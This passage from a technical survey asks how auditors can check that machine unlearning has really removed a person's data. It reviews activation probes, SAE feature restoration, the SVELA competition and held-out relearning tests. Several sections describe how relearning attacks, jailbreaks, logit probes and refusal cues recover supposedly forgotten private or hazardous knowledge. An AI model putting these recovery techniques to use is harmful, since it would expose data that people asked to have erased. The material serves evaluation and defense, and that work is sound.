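For one CIFAR-10 class, the verifier accepted 99.2% of SCRUB runs. Gao and colleagues and Yong and colleagues tested SCRUB on the same collection and the same type of network, though in separate runs, so their results can be set side by side:

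| Test | Result for SCRUB | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the original model | Accepted in 99.2% of runs | Retraining accepted in 99.6% |
| Linear probe on the forgotten class | 74.79% accuracy | Retrained model 77.35%, original 94.02% |
| Similarity to retrained models | 0.517 | Another retrained model 0.800, original 0.580 |

These results are compatible. SCRUB changed how the model processes the forgotten class, and the change was specific to that class. Much of the class can still be read from the activations, though no more than from a retrained model's. On average, the activations moved in roughly the direction retraining would have moved them, but the alignment score did not improve.

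Another method could change a model just as much without moving it towards the reference. Suppose the original model is at the point (0, 0) and the retrained reference is at (1, 0). If unlearning moves the model to (0, 1), it has moved as far as retraining would have moved it, but its distance from the reference has grown from 1 to about 1.41. A test that compares the model only with the original can measure how far it moved, but not whether it ended up farther from the reference.

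Zhou and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They trained models further on the pictures meant to be forgotten, using correct labels, which changes the activations but strengthens the knowledge. The verifier rejected 96.8% of these models for class requests, so it does not accept just any change. It is less reliable when a request is mostly but not fully carried out. When they carried out only 75% of a request, the verifier still accepted 84.2% of models for classes and 64.7% for individual pictures, so a company that unlearned 15 of Velde's 20 pages might pass.

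*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports classifiers that can detect from a language model's text or activations whether it has undergone unlearning. These classifiers are useful for catching a company that did nothing, but even a perfect one would not show that the data is gone.

### Evidence from language models

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measured in bits how much information survives unlearning. They started from the yes-or-no question of whether a given text belongs to the forget set. If half the test texts do, a model's activations can carry at most one bit of information about the answer.

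Goel and colleagues train two simple classifiers to answer the question, one using the original model's activations and the other using the unlearned model's, and train them to agree on every text. Anything the pair can still predict must come from information present in both models, which they call residual knowledge. If the pair's remaining uncertainty averages 0.59 bits per text, the residual knowledge is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41 bits. Information found only in the original model counts as unlearned.

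In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the residual knowledge of TOFU's invented authors was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 in a model retrained without those authors. The retrained model is a much cleaner reference here than for image probes, probably because a model can distinguish airplanes from other pictures without ever having seen one, but needs some trace of training to tell TOFU's forgotten authors from the retained ones, who are similar in style.

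Different methods also did best on the internal and output tests. In Gemma, a method called NPO scored well above RMU on an output-based measure, at 0.73 against 0.56. But NPO left 0.23 bits of residual knowledge, while RMU left only 0.07.

The exact figures deserve some caution. By definition, the residual and unlearned information should add up to what the original model held, regardless of the unlearning method, but in Llama they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. The ranking of the methods, which was the same in all three model families, is probably more trustworthy. Goel and colleagues treat their estimate of residual knowledge as a lower bound, so a high value is a warning, but the model may still retain knowledge when the value is low.

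RMU withstands simple linear probes, but *Do LLMs Really Forget?* describes a stronger probe that recovered a good deal of what RMU was supposed to have removed. This probe replaces the model's last stage with one trained to write out answers from the activations of a chosen layer. The researchers train it on some of the forgotten questions and test it on others. A multiple-choice probe fails as soon as unlearning scrambles the order of a few options, even though the rest of the answer may still be readable.

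In one example, a Llama 2 model trained with NPO to unlearn a set of news articles was asked what year a television presenter hosted a certain stag party. The model answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end gave the correct answer, 2005.

The same work explains why some of this information cannot show up in any output test. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If the only two possible words score 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, and adding 5 to both scores leaves those probabilities unchanged. A fact stored along a direction that raises every score equally therefore doesn't affect the output, although it remains in the activation.

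However, a probe this powerful needs a control. In Llama 2 7B, the new last stage has about 131 million weights, enough to learn a lot from the answers used to train it. If some of those answers mention that Velde wrote about Belgian mosses, the probe might guess "Ghent" for any model. As with images, the useful measure is how much more the probe recovers from the unlearned model than from one retrained without the data.

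### Stronger output tests

Some of the gap between internal and output tests comes from weak output tests. Cosma and Finke used a membership attack that applies a single threshold to the loss, and Hayes and colleagues had already shown that such attacks miss records that LiRA's approach detects. Cosma and Finke's methods might not have passed a harder test.

A model's output probabilities can also reveal personal data that its answers don't. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one experiment that recovered 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes from these probabilities. An auditor with access to them should use them before concluding that only an internal test can find the retained data.

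### Whole activations and units tied to a person

Almost none of this evidence comes from person-specific features. In most of the tests, only the choice of records is specific to a person, and the auditor reads the whole activation.

| Test | What it reads | What is specific to the person or topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Whole activations before the last layer | The labelled pictures of the forgotten class |
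| Yong and colleagues | Whole activations before the last layer | The pictures of the forgotten class |
| Cosma and Finke | Whole activations before the last layer | The person's records |
| Zhou and colleagues | Whole activations, at one or several layers | The forgotten pictures, which may all show one person |
| Goel and colleagues | Whole activations at the final layer | The forget set as a group |
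| *Do LLMs Really Forget?* | Whole activations, layer by layer | The questions about the forgotten data |
| Hong and colleagues | Single vectors in the weights | The vector itself |

A linear probe reads the whole activation, so it avoids some of the faults of features. In the earlier toy example, it could pick up the trace that the Velde feature missed, and absorption could not hide that trace. But a probe can also learn information from its labelled examples that was never in the model.

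The exception in the table is *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for "concept vectors", lists of numbers in a model's weights that each encode one concrete concept. To interpret a vector, they multiplied it by the model's vocabulary table and saw which words scored highest. For a Harry Potter vector, these would be names and places from the books. They collected hundreds of concept vectors from two open language models and checked what unlearning methods did to them.

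The methods barely changed the vectors. They mostly stopped the model from using them, so the knowledge remained in the weights even when the model no longer expressed it. When Hong and colleagues destroyed the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became harder to trick into revealing it. This is good evidence that the vectors carried the knowledge, and the best support here for checking a unit tied to one subject.

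An intact vector gives an auditor reason to suspect suppression, but a destroyed one doesn't show that the facts are gone, because the model may store them elsewhere. The comparison with a retrained model that made the other tests useful is also hard to make here, because retraining from different random weights may not produce a vector in the same place. Someone as obscure as Velde may have no vector at all.

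## Can an internal test tell a forgotten person from one never learned?

To look for traces of Nora Velde inside a model, an auditor needs to know what the model would look like if it had never learned about her. Such a model could still recognise her name as a Flemish woman's and guess where she lives. A reference model retrained without her data would provide the comparison, but when researchers cannot afford to train one, they often use invented people as a substitute.

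### What ignorance looks like

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's activations on a question that names its subject with those on the same question without the name. Subtracting one from the other leaves roughly what the name contributes. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

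The study measured scatter as one minus the average squared cosine between directions. Two directions 10 degrees apart score 0.03, and two 60 degrees apart score 0.75. In each of ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, questions about TOFU's invented authors scored higher than questions about Harry Potter, by 0.69 on average.

Some of this gap may also arise because the 100 TOFU questions cover at least five authors, since each author has only 20, while all the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world. Harry Potter is also far better known than Velde, so Velde's score might fall anywhere between the TOFU and Harry Potter scores.

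Telling famous people from invented ones is also easier than the auditor's task, which is to tell people the model has forgotten from people it never learned about. Peleg and colleagues examined about 45 unlearned models and found that those with more scatter tended to be harder to attack by putting examples in the prompt (a correlation of about −0.5). But the direction of the relationship depended on the kind of attack, so more scatter doesn't always mean safer unlearning.

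### The SVELA competition

*SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this harder problem. EVALITA is an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Teams received models that had undergone unlearning and had to label invented people as retained, forgotten or never seen.

The benchmark had 800 invented actors and film directors, 200 each in Italian, Spanish, French and German. Each person had 20 facts, such as a birthplace, first role, home address and phone number, with one question per fact. Every question included the person's full name.

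The organisers fine-tuned two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and applied one of five unlearning methods to each copy:

- further fine-tuning on the retained data alone;
- gradient ascent;
- Gradient Difference;
- KL minimisation, which makes the forgotten answers less likely while holding predictions on retained data close to the original model's;
- preference optimisation, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

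In the first subtask, each person belonged entirely to one class. In the second, each fact had its own class, so a model might retain someone's career but forget their phone number. About 64% of the items were retained, 16% forgotten and 20% never seen. The organisers ran the teams' code on models whose unlearning methods the teams did not know.

The score was macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three classes:

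F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a system's "forgotten" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of forgotten people it finds. Guessing at random, with each label used as often as it occurs, gives a precision and recall of 0.16 for the forgotten class, so its F1 is also 0.16. The same reasoning gives F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.20 for the other two classes, so the macro-F1 is (0.64 + 0.16 + 0.20) / 3, or 0.333. Labelling everyone "retained" gives a macro-F1 of 0.260.

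| System | People, 1B | People, 3B | Facts, 1B | Facts, 3B | F1 for forgotten people, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| priyam_saha17 | 0.343 | 0.356 | 0.335 | 0.334 | 0.177 |
| MALTO | 0.336 | 0.353 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.171 |
| Eraserhead | 0.318 | 0.328 | 0.288 | 0.284 | 0.127 |
| ItaLib | 0.318 | 0.311 | – | – | 0.064 |
| Official baseline | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.265 | 0.271 | 0.065 |
| Random guessing in proportion | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.160 |

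All four teams beat the official baseline, but that baseline labelled nearly everything "retained". The winner beat random guessing by at most 0.023 on people and by almost nothing on facts.

### What the systems measured

The official baseline had each model write 40 tokens in answer to a question. At each step, it averaged the scores the model gave to every token in its vocabulary, and a simple classifier used the 40 averages. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli added measures of the scores' spread, their extremes and the model's uncertainty.

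*priyam_saha17 at SVELA* (Saha, 2026) describes the winning system, which also used the model's activations. It averaged the final layer's activations over all the tokens in a prompt and compressed them to 128 numbers for people or 200 for facts. A small neural network then combined these with measures of the model's confidence. When the system labelled people in the 3-billion-parameter models as forgotten, it was right 21% to 26% of the time, depending on the unlearning method. That is better than the 16% expected from guessing, but too low for an auditor to rely on.

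Munis, Sabato and colleagues came second using features from the model's attention heads, its output probabilities and the change in its activations from one layer to the next (*MALTO at SVELA*).

Both leading systems had looked much better during development. Saha's classifier labelled people almost perfectly in its own validation data, a random fifth of the 912 labelled questions. Munis and colleagues show that such a split can mislead. Their classifier also did well when questions about the same person appeared in both the training and validation data, but its performance fell steeply when they put all of each person's questions in the same set. It had probably learned to recognise particular names, which didn't help in the final test because everyone there was new. An auditor who tunes a test on one group of people therefore needs to check it on others.

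### Two readings of the Turin result

Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero (2026), in *Ita-Lib at SVELA*, relied on activations alone. They averaged the last four layers' activations over the tokens of each question, compressed the result to 512 numbers and trained a small neural network on it. Across five unlearning methods and two model sizes, the network's F1 score for forgotten people was only 0.05 to 0.10.

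Yassine and colleagues suggest that unlearning had produced "synthetic ignorance", in which forgotten people looked much like people the model had never encountered. If so, the classifier's failure is a good sign for privacy. But they also point out that forgotten people made up only a small share of the training data, which biased the classifier towards other labels. If that bias explains the failure, we can learn little about the models from it.

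The classifier's other results support the second explanation. In the 1-billion-parameter models, its precision was 0.64 for retained people, 0.15 for forgotten people and 0.19 for people never seen. These figures almost exactly match how common each class was, so the classifier's labels were practically uninformative. Even if unlearning had made forgotten people look unknown, a good classifier should still have separated retained people from the rest.

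Suppose unlearning worked perfectly, and a system identified every retained person but had to guess between "forgotten" and "never seen". Its F1 scores would be about 0.44 and 0.56 on those two classes and 1 on the retained class, for a macro-F1 of 0.67. The Turin classifier scored less than half of that.

It also had very few examples of forgotten people to learn from. Saha reports 144 labelled questions about them, which would cover only about seven people if each person came with all 20 questions.

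### Forgotten in name only

A stronger test on similar models found clear traces. In *FAME*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) introduced the larger collection from which the competition drew its people. They tested the same five unlearning methods on the same two Llama models, and also trained a reference model without the forgotten people. The table gives the results for unlearning whole people in the larger model. Answer overlap measures how closely the model's wording matches the correct answers, and a membership score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

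| Model | Answer overlap on forgotten people | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.2 | 0.903 |
| Retrained without them | 29.2 | 0.507 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 43.3 | 0.869 |
| Gradient ascent | 49.7 | 0.898 |
| Gradient Difference | 40.4 | 0.857 |
| KL minimisation | 40.8 | 0.849 |
| Preference optimisation | 32.4 | 0.868 |

The membership scores stayed far above the retrained model's, so the forgotten people still looked like people the model had learned. The smaller model gave similar results, except after gradient ascent, which lowered the score to 0.557 by wrecking the model. Recognising names cannot explain the high scores, because the same attack would then have worked on the retrained model too.

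The table also shows a problem with the competition's labels. Gradient ascent removed essentially nothing from the larger model, yet the competition would label the people it targeted "forgotten". The label records an attempt at unlearning, as in Zhou and colleagues' verifier. Some people labelled "forgotten" may have been hard to distinguish from retained ones because the model still knew them.

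To separate the two explanations, researchers could train the Turin classifier on many more people, with equal numbers in each class, and run it on the model before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. If it detected people before unlearning but classified them as unknown in both the unlearned and retrained models, the claim of synthetic ignorance would be much more convincing. Researchers would also need stronger probes, such as the one in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, because one weak classifier is not enough to tell the explanations apart.

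Some unlearning methods make forgotten people easier to spot because the model refuses to answer questions about them instead of guessing. In one of Savelli and colleagues' examples, the invented Monica Hughes was born on 21 March 1987. The retrained model confidently gave a date in 1984, while the model trained with preference optimisation answered that it wasn't well-versed in the subject. A model guesses wrongly about people it never learned, so an unusual refusal is a sign that someone asked to be forgotten. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) lists typical refusal phrases, including claims that a subject is missing from the training data, and describes an attack that reconstructs the topics of forgotten questions. In the competition, forgotten people were also slightly easier to detect when the unlearning method was preference optimisation.

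### Restoring a forgotten class

A test can also fail by finding "retained" data in a model that never had it. The clearest example is *Suppression or Deletion*, which used SAE features to restore forgotten classes in image classifiers.

They started from a vision model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection, and fine-tuned it on two smaller collections with ten classes each. They then applied 12 unlearning methods, including retraining, to make the models forget birds in one collection and petrol pumps in the other. In each case they selected the 20 or 40 SAE features that best indicated the class. The selection seems sound, since switching these features off lowered accuracy on the class by at least 82 percentage points and barely affected accuracy on the other classes.

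To restore the class, they changed each selected feature in the unlearned model:

restored value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

Suppose the main bird feature has a strength of 2.0 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one. The test adds ten times the difference to the unlearned value, giving 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 15.5, almost eight times the original strength. The remaining layers then process the altered activation. If the model recognises birds again, the study concludes that unlearning had only suppressed its ability to recognise them.

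The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class before and after restoration at layer 10, the deepest of the three layers tested.

| Method | Birds before | Birds restored | Petrol pumps before | Petrol pumps restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| SSD, which weakens selected weights | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
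| Retraining from the pretrained model | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 99.0% |

Eight of the 12 methods, including retraining, exceeded 80% in at least one layer on both collections. The retrained model had never seen the forgotten pictures during fine-tuning, yet its test result was much the same as SCRUB's.

### Why a surviving feature is not proof

*Suppression or Deletion* attributes this to features learned in pretraining, and concludes that even retraining only suppresses a class. That conclusion is reasonable if the goal is for the model to know nothing about birds from any source. But if the goal is to remove the influence of particular bird pictures, the retrained model meets it by definition, so the test's result is a false alarm.

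The same could happen with Velde. A feature that responds to her name may depend on more general ones for Flemish surnames, botanists and Belgium, all of which a model can learn without her article. If an auditor treated any surviving or restorable feature as retained data, a company that had honestly retrained its model could fail the audit.

The restoration formula is also a problem because it adds information from the original model. If a feature survived unlearning at full strength, the difference in the formula is zero and the test changes nothing, while the features that unlearning weakened most are changed most. A high score therefore shows that the later layers can still use a strong bird signal when the test supplies it, but not that the unlearned model still produces that signal itself.

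For the same reason, a score of zero may not prove deletion. After EU-K, the reset layers may be unable to use features copied from the original model, regardless of what the earlier layers still contain.

These results come from whole classes of pictures, and a model probably learns much less about one obscure botanist in pretraining than about birds. But a language model's pretraining data may contain Velde's own article. If a company deletes her records only from its fine-tuning data and retrains from the same pretrained model, the retrained model could still contain her information and would not be a valid reference. The reference has to start from a point before the model was trained on any of her data.

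### The comparisons an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor has a probe that scores how strongly a model connects a name with living in Ghent, from 0 to 1. These invented readings show how much the conclusion depends on what the auditor compares:

| Model | Name in the question | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nora Velde | 0.90 |
| Unlearned | Nora Velde | 0.40 |
| Unlearned | An invented Belgian botanist | 0.10 |
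| Unlearned | A real person with a similar surname | 0.33 |
| Retrained without her data | Nora Velde | 0.37 |

The reading of 0.90 shows that the test can detect Velde. Researchers sometimes skip this check. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that a model that handles images and text had never properly learned the invented people in an unlearning benchmark, so its ignorance of them afterwards didn't show that unlearning had worked.

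Velde's 0.40 looks like strong evidence of retained data only when compared with the invented botanist's score. The model retrained without Velde's records scores just 0.03 lower. That difference could easily be chance, so the auditor would need several retrained models to see how much the score varies. Cosma and Finke's reference-free score for faces lacked the comparison with a retrained model.

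Invented names are still useful when retraining is impossible, but they have to resemble the real one. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for membership inference, matches seen and unseen texts on three characteristics and checks that the unseen texts are absent from the training data. Under those conditions, the best attack had an AUC of only 0.68. Invented controls for Velde should likewise match her language, profession and kind of name, and the auditor should ask the model the same questions about each of them.

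Yamashita and colleagues use the original model's activations on unknown names instead of a retrained model's activations. This is practical, but it ignores whatever a retrained model would still associate with Velde's real name.

Testing people with similar names can reveal those associations. A model trained without Velde's data may still connect her surname with Ghent simply because it knows about Henry van de Velde, the Belgian architect who designed the university library's tower there. In the table, the reading of 0.33 for a similar surname suggests that most of Velde's 0.40 comes from her name. The two main collections of invented people do little to test this. In samples of FAME's people, for instance, every name was unique, but a real company may have to forget one Maria Rossi and remember the others. The "known name" features that some researchers use would be especially vulnerable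 to such confusion.

The auditor also has to separate stored facts from ones the model can infer. *ShadowBench* (2026) asked unlearned models questions that identified real people by linked facts instead of by name. For popular people, the models often worked out the forbidden name in their reasoning and used it to reach the answer. The models never did this for obscure people, but still answered 60% to 90% of the questions about them correctly. The study attributes this to direct links between facts that survived unlearning.

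Such links would be a serious failure in Velde's case. But some answers may follow from general knowledge or data about other people, and a high score alone cannot show how many. The auditor should put the same questions to a model trained without her records, and give more weight to facts that nobody could deduce, such as a phone number, than to her city or profession.

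## Does relearning expose data that the features no longer show?

The tests so far examine an unlearned model as the company hands it over. A relearning test trains the model a little further and checks whether the forgotten information comes back. This test matters most for open-weight models.

Relearning can bring back information that prompting does not reveal. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered a model's accuracy on the forgotten data from about 79% to almost zero. Accuracy stayed at 0.03% with paraphrased questions and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), but relearning raised it to 78.21%. A recovery like this does not by itself show whether the model had kept the information or learned it again from the extra training.

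### Training on some facts and testing on others

To separate the two explanations, an auditor can hold some facts back. For Nora Velde, the test would go as follows:

1. Split the forgotten facts about her into a training group and a test group, so that nobody could work out the test facts from the training facts.
2. Ask the unlearned model about the test facts.
3. Train it briefly on the training facts only.
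4. Ask about the test facts again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a model that never had her data.

Here is a hypothetical result:

| Model | Accuracy on test facts before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 5% | 70% | 65 points |
| Never trained on Velde's data | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

The control's gain of 5 points shows how much the training helps a model that has nothing to recover, perhaps because it learns the format of the questions. The unlearned model gained 60 points more. The training data contained none of the test facts, so the model must already have held most of them.

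The test works if unlearning trained the model not to answer any questions about Velde. Training it on a few facts about her then reverses this, and the model can give the other facts again.

Training on the tested facts provides much weaker evidence. If an auditor trains a model on the sentence "Nora Velde lives in Ghent" and it then answers "Ghent", it may have learned the answer from that training. Some researchers count training steps instead, because they expect a model to relearn a fact faster than it learns a new one. But in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), training directly on a secret brought it back in one to three steps, depending on how the researchers had edited the model, and the unedited model needed two. These counts mean little unless we know how many steps a model that never had the secret would need.

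The facts also have to be independent. If the training group contains Velde's street, a model may guess her city from it.

### The experiments that introduced the design

The held-out design comes from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), which starts from a strict definition of removal. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which year was the true one.

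They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Each dataset had five groups of 157 facts. They unlearned all five groups, trained the model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. To make sure that the results did not depend on one wording, they unlearned the facts as plain text but used multiple-choice questions for the relearning and the test. They summarised the results as a recovery rate:

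recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after relearning / accuracy of the original model after the same training

For knowledge from pretraining, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. That rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options gets 25% right.

Another dataset contained randomly generated names and years of birth, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after training on four groups, so one person's year of birth revealed almost nothing about another's. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35% on this dataset. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, the model that had never seen the data would have a recovery rate of just over 31%, so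 these two methods may have removed almost everything.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If they are right, results on the invented people in benchmarks such as TOFU, whom models learn about through fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for Velde, whose article was in the pretraining data.

They also tried a case closer to individual erasure requests. They trained the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, then trained only the second half to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the others. Relearning raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%, about 52 points above the never-trained model. An auditor who checked only the later layers might have found the features inactive, even though the first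 half of the model had not changed since it learned the birthdays.

### One person offers too few facts

With 157 test facts and two runs, Deeb and Roger's results have a margin of error of at most 5.5 percentage points. Nobody can collect that many independent facts about Velde, and few are available even for celebrities. *RepSelect* (2026) tests relearning on ten of the famous people in RWKU with 164 fill-in-the-blank questions, or about 16 per person. If an auditor trained the model on eight facts about one person and tested it on the other eight, the margin of error at 50% accuracy would be about 35 points. Such a test might detect an excess of 60 points, but not one of 20.

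Keeping the two groups apart is also hard. In *RepSelect*, the attacker trains on a random half of 801 passages about the ten people. Several passages about a celebrity may well mention the same spouse or birthplace, so some of the tested facts could also appear in the training half.

An auditor could instead train on facts about other people whose data the company has unlearned, and keep all of Velde's facts for the test. The birthday experiments did this, since each fact concerned a different person. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also suggests that forgotten facts can return together. In its experiments, fine-tuning on a few forgotten or closely related examples restored knowledge of hazardous topics, while unrelated examples did not. Training on biology even restored some knowledge of cybersecurity, which the biology examples are very unlikely to have taught.

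But this approach assumes the company hid everyone's data in a similar way. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if each fact is hidden in a separate part of the network. If the company handled Velde's request alone, months after everyone else's, training the model on the other people's data might not bring back anything about her.

### How much comes back

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested relearning on TOFU's invented authors and gave the same training to a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. The table gives extraction scores for Llama 3.2 3B, where a higher score means the model reproduces more of the forgotten answers. The last three columns show the score after further training on retained data, forgotten data or both.

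| Model | Before | After retained data | After forgotten data | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the authors | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| FRP | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.147 |

Before relearning, the RMU model reproduced slightly less than the control, a model that had never seen the authors, so it would have passed this output test. After training on both kinds of data, the RMU model scored 0.755 and the control only 0.082. The control gained very little from this training, so nearly all of the RMU model's gain must have come from what it already held.

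RMU also did well on one of the internal tests described earlier, where Goel and colleagues found little residual knowledge in the activations of models unlearned with it. The two studies tested different models, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But together they suggest that a model's activations can show little residual knowledge even when relearning would restore that knowledge.

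FRP, which Chen and colleagues propose, resisted relearning best. It sets to zero weights that matter more for forgotten text than for retained text. However, the resulting model scored 0.499 for general usefulness, compared with 0.658 for the model trained without the forgotten authors.

It works because training adjusts a weight only when the weight's input is active. If an input is active on text about Velde but not on other text, training on the other text cannot undo a change to the weights that input feeds. Chen and colleagues use this to make a forecast without running an attack. They measure how closely the weight changes line up with the weights important for forgotten text, then subtract the same measure for retained text.

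Across 30 unlearned models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the gain after relearning on both kinds of data, so models with higher scores tended to recover less. The total distance the weights had moved correlated much more weakly with the gain (−0.36). But the score mainly separates methods that change a few selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them. It is much less useful for ranking methods within the second group, which includes most common methods.

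### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause in a model's activations. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations on forgotten text and found the principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. The first few, called the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, and many texts share them. The remaining, minor components carry more of what distinguishes one text from another.

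For each component, they measured how much of the change from unlearning a relearning attack reversed:

recovery ratio = (unlearned value − relearned value) / (unlearned value − original value)

Suppose an activation has a value of 10 along one component in the original model, 2 after unlearning and 9.2 after relearning. The recovery ratio is (2 − 9.2) / (2 − 10) = 0.9, so relearning has undone 90% of the change.

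Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less along the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this pattern:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cT is 1, a component with a variance of 3 recovers 95% of its change, while one with a variance of 0.03 recovers only 3%. With ten times as many steps, the first recovers completely and the second about 26%. The derivation treats training as if it changed the model in a simple linear way, so the formula describes a tendency rather than exact amounts.

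One remedy removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the changes fall on the minor components. It was tested on hazardous cybersecurity questions with a held-out relearning attack. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of a model's MLP blocks away from their original directions, and CIR removes dominant directions from each weight update.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
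|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The remedy hardly helped RMU on its own, but combined with CIR it brought accuracy after relearning much closer to the 25% expected from guessing. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the last two columns, which fell from 17.0 points in the second-to-last row to 5.7 in the last. Part of that drop is because the model in the last row had higher accuracy before relearning. Accuracy after relearning is a fairer measure, and it fell from 37.2% to 31.6%.

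Removing 32 dominant components led to lower accuracy after relearning than removing 32 middle-ranked directions (36.9% accuracy) or 32 random ones (37.6%), which further supports the explanation.

This account gives another reason to doubt that silent features show the data was unlearned. Zehavi and colleagues argue that ordinary SAE training favours concepts that account for large variations in activations. If an SAE's features mostly follow the dominant components, the changes that relearning reverses fastest could silence them, while information about Velde survives in minor components that the SAE reconstructs poorly. This remains a conjecture, because Xiao and colleagues did not use SAEs.

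### When relearning fails

A model that resists relearning may still retain the data. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes image classifiers in which ordinary relearning failed to restore a forgotten class, although images of that class still formed a cluster in their activations. An attack designed around that cluster could restore the class.

The result of an attack also depends on its settings. Deeb and Roger tested a model whose developers had used a method meant to make fine-tuning harder. By trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

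Some unlearning methods do seem to withstand retraining. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The last figure is only 15%, but with so few questions the true rate could be from about 7% to 27%.

A model can also resist relearning too strongly. If it learns about Velde more slowly than a model that has never encountered her, it still carries a trace of the unlearning. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones after a short relearning attack. Every unlearned model produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the retrained model for handwritten digits, and more for celebrity faces. These figures come from single runs, but the retrained models were needed to show that the digit models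 were unusually resistant and the face models unusually easy to restore.

### An internal change that goes with more recovery

A relearning test costs much more than reading a model's activations or weights, so it would help if an internal measure could forecast the result. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how much unlearning changed a model's sensitivity to the forgotten text. For each weight, they calculated how strongly a small adjustment would affect the loss on that text, squared the result and averaged it over many passages. They then compared the resulting lists before and after unlearning:

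change = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

If a model had only two weights, with sensitivities of 4 and 3 before unlearning and 4 and 2 afterwards, the change would be 1/5, or 20%.

One study applied 11 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B to remove hazardous knowledge, then trained each resulting model on 50 forgotten documents. Models whose sensitivity had changed more tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65). An auditor who took a large internal change as a sign of lasting removal would therefore have tended to favor the models that recovered more.

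The individual results show where the correlation comes from. The original model's accuracy on the forgotten topics was 57%.

| Models | Change in sensitivity | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that barely changed | At most 0.08% | 57% | 57% |
| Five that changed but still worked | 6.06–7.60% | 26–52% | 56–58% |
| Three that collapsed | 2.81–14.21% | 23–26% | 25–26% |

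The first three models had forgotten nothing, so they had nothing to regain. The last three were too badly damaged for brief training to repair. The middle five all returned to roughly the original accuracy, whatever their starting point, so their gains mostly reflect how much each had lost rather than how well it resisted relearning. Among these five, the rank correlation between the change and the gain is about −0.3, which is very weak evidence with so few models.

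The attack also lacked a control model that had never been trained on the data to be unlearned, so the results cannot show how much the models learned from the 50 documents. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend using the measure to decide which models need more testing, and they do not treat a large change as proof of lasting removal.

### Reading a name that the model does not give

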